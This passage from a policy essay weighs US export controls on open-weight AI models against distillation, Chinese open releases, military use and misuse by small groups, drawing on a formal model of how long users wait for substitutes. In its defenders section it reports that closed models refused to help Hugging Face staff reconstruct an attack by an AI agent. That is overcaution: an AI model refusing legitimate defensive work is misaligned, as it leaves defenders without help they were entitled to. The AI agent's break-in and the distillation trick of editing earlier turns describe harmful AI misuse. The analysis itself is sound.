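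The evidence that NTIA cited in 2024 concerned Llama's architecture and training process, not its weights. Other laboratories can learn both from a technical paper and train their own weights. A control that covered weights but not papers would not prevent this, and one that covered papers would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

A developer can distil a closed model without its weights, by training on answers collected through the hosted service. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. The developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

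A licence rule for open weights would not affect those hosted services. Open American models are easier to distil, since a distiller can run them privately with no account to lose, but closed models are stronger and so more useful to distil. Better identity checks, detection of suspicious accounts and penalties for the companies involved would address the problem more directly. The licence rule would also not affect American data-labelling firms, which earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories, according to a Forbes estimate that the committees cite.

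How much distillation has helped Chinese models is uncertain, and Taboga treats both its effectiveness and its cost as unresolved. If distillation has helped a lot, a successful crackdown on it would widen the gap between Chinese and American models and weaken premise 2. But the United States could carry out that crackdown without requiring licenses for open releases.

### The shift came without a control

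Chinese open models overtook American ones while American developers were free to publish their weights. The Diffusion Rule, which nobody enforced, exempted open weights anyway. No American control on weights can therefore have caused China's rise, though the rise is good evidence for premise 2.

Some of the causes were commercial. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. R1's success encouraged other Chinese companies to publish models. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on its site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each published eight or nine times as many as before. Publishing weights also suits a company that is short of computing power. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of announcing K3, and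 *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

The Chinese government encouraged the trend. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committees say state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. American chip controls may have contributed too. Jin and colleagues looked at how often developers copied language-model code repositories to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per repository for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. This association fits the idea that Chinese developers turned to open models partly because they couldn't count on American technology, though Jin and colleagues don't claim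 that the controls caused the change.

American companies' own decisions mattered as well. Meta, whose Llama models were the leading American open family, released few models after Llama 4 in April 2025. Its share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi took most of its place. This is the nearest thing to a test of premise 3, but it is imperfect because OpenRouter's figures can't show how many users moved to closed American models. Many may have, since Taboga notes that the use of closed models also kept growing after R1.

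The objection's forecast is less dramatic because American developers have already lost their lead in open models, so a control introduced now could not cause that loss. Removing the threat of a control would not restore the lead unless someone in the United States paid to train better open models and published them. A broad control would do its damage by discouraging that investment, just when the adoption of GPT-OSS and Nemotron has shown that large American open models can still find users.

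## The case for controls: who gains from an open release

Part of premise 4 is that the security risk that prompted the control would remain even if the United States withheld its open models. Supporters of controls doubt that this is true for every user. They fear proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals, and they distinguish two kinds of user. Sophisticated adversaries are states or well-funded groups that can build, steal or buy a substitute for a withheld model. Opportunistic misusers are people or small groups who can do harm only with tools that are easy to get. A control might therefore stop a small criminal gang even if it made no difference to the Chinese military.

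### What a developer gives up by publishing

The argument is older than the current Chinese models. In 2023 Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could find other ways to share them. Much of the case rests on the fact that a developer who wrongly keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but one who wrongly publishes it can't get the copies back. The developer also has to judge the risk without knowing how other people might retrain the model in the years after its release.

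The loss of monitoring also makes the risk harder to assess. NTIA noted that American developers cannot tell when or how foreign militaries use weights that the militaries run themselves. If few cases of misuse come to light, that may be because few occur or because nobody can see them.

Users can remove a published model's safeguards, and a sophisticated adversary will, but a casual misuser may not know how or may not bother. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policies, assumes for illustration that default safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13 percent less effective. If those figures are roughly right, an open model with safeguards is considerably safer than one without them, though still riskier than a closed model whose developer can watch for abuse.

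Supporters of open release reply that wide access also helps defenders, who can find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive, in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, July 27, 2026), thinks it at least as likely that attackers would gain more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if customers distrusted open ones, but the point about biology doesn't depend on who makes it. Software is a more favourable case for defenders because they can sometimes distribute a fix within days.

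Official tests in 2026 concentrated on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found in July that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey. The institute's 2025 tests had put the lag at six to ten months. It also estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures cover only the advertised price of running the model. A real attacker would also need a target, skilled people and some way in, and the institute had only a handful of simulated networks to test on. Still, someone misusing a model could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, so they don't need the best model.

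### American models in Chinese military research

A second argument for controls concerns China's government. American chip controls are meant to make training advanced models slow and expensive for Chinese laboratories. NTIA warned in 2024 that open American weights could undercut these controls, because a laboratory that downloads a finished model doesn't need the chips used to train it. It could instead spend the money on adapting the model, as many Chinese developers once did with Meta's Llama.

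The best-documented military case also involves Llama. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They retrained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions and process intelligence, and called it ChatBIT. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

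Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce it once the weights were public. How much the PLA gained is less clear. The ChatBIT team used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice-president called "a drop in the ocean", and Reuters found no evidence that the model had entered service. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, reports that the researchers themselves thought language models made up too much information to be suitable for direct use in intelligence work.

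Chinese military users have since had more domestic models to choose from. Haver judged that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta and other foreign developers, as well as on DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba models, and that the PLA rapidly adopted DeepSeek in early 2025. In a report in BusinessWorld, Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, also concluded from procurement documents that the PLA was adopting Chinese models. The 2026 tenders that the House committees found fit the same pattern. Tenders show what the military wants to buy but not what it downloads quietly, so they can't prove that it has stopped using American weights, though they suggest that it no longer needs them for much.

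Chinese military researchers also learn from closed American models, and a control on open weights would not have stopped them from doing so. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found researchers using answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train small specialised systems that run locally (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026).

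The argument about China was stronger when Llama led the field. It would become strong again if an American company published the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones, because a Chinese laboratory would then get for free a model it lacks the chips to train. The laboratory would still need chips to run the model.

### How much a release adds when substitutes exist

Objectors answer that withholding a model achieves nothing if the people it is meant to stop can get another. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts an export policy based on marginal risk with one that would control any model with a sensitive capability, however common that capability was. RAND, a think tank that took the risks seriously, also raised this problem, telling NTIA that anyone trying to control open models "should consider which foreign actors could re-create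 equally capable models".

Commey makes the objectors' answer more precise by asking how long each kind of user would have to wait for a substitute. The wait depends on the user's acquisition rate, λ, which combines every route: building a model, stealing one, distilling one, buying access through an intermediary, or downloading a foreign release. Commey assumes each user's rate stays constant, so the average wait is 1/λ. A user with a rate of 0.95 per year would wait about 1.05 years on average.

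If we divide time t into n short intervals, the chance that a user gets through one interval without finding a substitute is roughly 1 − λt/n. The chance that the user is still waiting after all n intervals is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of having found a substitute by time t is therefore 1 − e^(−λt).

If the developer publishes the model at the start, everyone has it for certain. Publication makes a difference only to users who would otherwise still be waiting. Let q stand for how useful the capability is to a given user. On average, the release has then added this much by time t:

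q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q·e^(−λt)

The table shows this calculation for one year, with Commey's illustrative rates and q set to 1 for everyone. "Defenders" here are the many organisations and volunteers who protect their own systems and maintain shared software.

| User | Acquisition rate λ (per year) | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds at one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
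| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | near 0 | very long | near 0 | nearly 1 |

On these numbers, withholding the model takes more capability from defenders than from sophisticated adversaries, because the adversaries are better at getting round the restriction. But it takes the most from opportunistic misusers. The objectors' answer works fairly well for comparing defenders with sophisticated adversaries, but badly for comparing them with opportunistic misusers.

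The rates are unmeasured assumptions. The result for adversaries and defenders is also sensitive to q. In Commey's baseline, the capability is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders after one year. Over any period shorter than about seven months, adversaries gain more. A government using these figures to plan for the next few months could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one using them to plan for the next few years.

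Nor does a gain in capability translate directly into harm or protection. Commey's fuller model adds the damage that misusers do, the good that defenders do, the other benefits of open models, and a one-time cost for releases that nobody can undo. It compares four policies:

- keeping the model behind a hosted service or other controlled access;
- giving it to selected defenders first and publishing it later;
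- publishing it with safeguards;
- publishing it with minimal restrictions.

Each policy came out best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions: publishing with safeguards in 43.6 percent, the defenders-first policy in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they aren't the odds that a policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best almost as often as publishing with safeguards. The totals are less informative than how the results change with the harm from opportunistic misuse. Controlled access came out best in only 2.5 percent of cases when that harm was lowest, and in 38.2 percent when it was highest.

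### What a Chinese release changes

If China's government already has an equally capable model, an American release adds nothing to what it can do. Commey finds that because control still takes something away from defenders, it can then be justified only by the opportunistic misuse and lasting damage it prevents. Equally capable Chinese models therefore badly weaken the case for denying American weights to China.

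Foreign models don't automatically weaken the argument for controls based on opportunistic misusers. If a Chinese military laboratory keeps a model to itself, only the PLA can use it as a substitute. A small criminal gang can download an equally capable model only if someone publishes it, and the gang must also be able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Few small groups own that many, though they might find a company willing to host the model for them.

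Commey's formula doesn't capture this well, because it treats each user's search for a substitute as independent of everyone else's, while an open Chinese release gives everyone a substitute on the same day. For opportunistic misusers, λ near 0 is a fair description only until that day. An American control would delay access until then. On the gap estimates, that delay is often zero for the open models American companies publish now, and roughly four to ten months for an open model as good as the best closed ones.

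How much those months help depends on the danger. Software companies could use them to find and repair many of the flaws the model would expose. If defenders need years to prepare for a biological threat, half a year would mostly postpone the problem, though postponing a catastrophe still has some value.

Defenders would also lose less under an American control because they could still use Chinese models. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial closed models refused to help because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the reconstruction with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they ran themselves, as Commey recounts. They could have done the same if the United States had controlled its own open weights. However, the House committees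 want to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure. If the government did that and also withheld the best American weights, the operators of that infrastructure would have fewer models to fall back on than other defenders.

### Measures in place of weight controls

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious candidate. Amodei puts chip controls first among the measures he prefers to a ban on open models, and argues that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. Chip controls also affect the models the PLA is buying, whereas controls on American weights do not. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers trained many of those models, including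 DeepSeek's, on chips designed in the United States.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use foreign data centres to rent advanced chips they couldn't buy. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

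It is too early to see what effect this has had. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but Chinese companies can still publish the ones they have already trained and get more out of the chips they have. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that better algorithms increasingly let laboratories work around the limit, as DeepSeek did.

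Action against distillation would address another way Chinese developers save on training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the US government had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation. Anthropic had acted on its own by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that can help them extract the model's reasoning. Measures like this may work against companies that need huge numbers of answers from a model. A military research group training one small, specialised system needs far fewer and is probably harder to spot. Better defences also can't remove what existing Chinese models have already learned.

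Of the proposed measures, testing before release targets opportunistic misuse most directly. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with exemptions for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The essay in Just Security also argues for deciding model by model rather than imposing blanket controls. Most models would presumably pass, so most developers would lose only some time and money.

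If a model fails the test and the government can't stop its release, the test serves only as a warning. If the government can stop it, the test is a licence requirement for that model, and the objections about lost users and free speech apply again, though to far fewer developers. A middle course is to give a risky model to selected defenders before publishing it. Commey shows that whether this works depends on how quickly defenders and adversaries act. If defenders need about five months on average to put protections in place and adversaries need about a year to find a substitute, a one-year head start has roughly a 70 percent chance of working. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, the chance drops to 11 percent.

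American testing would also miss Chinese models. Amodei concedes that testing has to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board", and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would be in danger too. Chinese policy gives some support for this view. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's speech in July encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. China already requires security assessments for some public AI services at home. Those rules don't apply to copies of Chinese models in other countries, so an agreement would have to cover what companies may publish. It would also have to include other countries whose laboratories can produce strong open models, or a developer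 there could publish what the United States and China had agreed to withhold.
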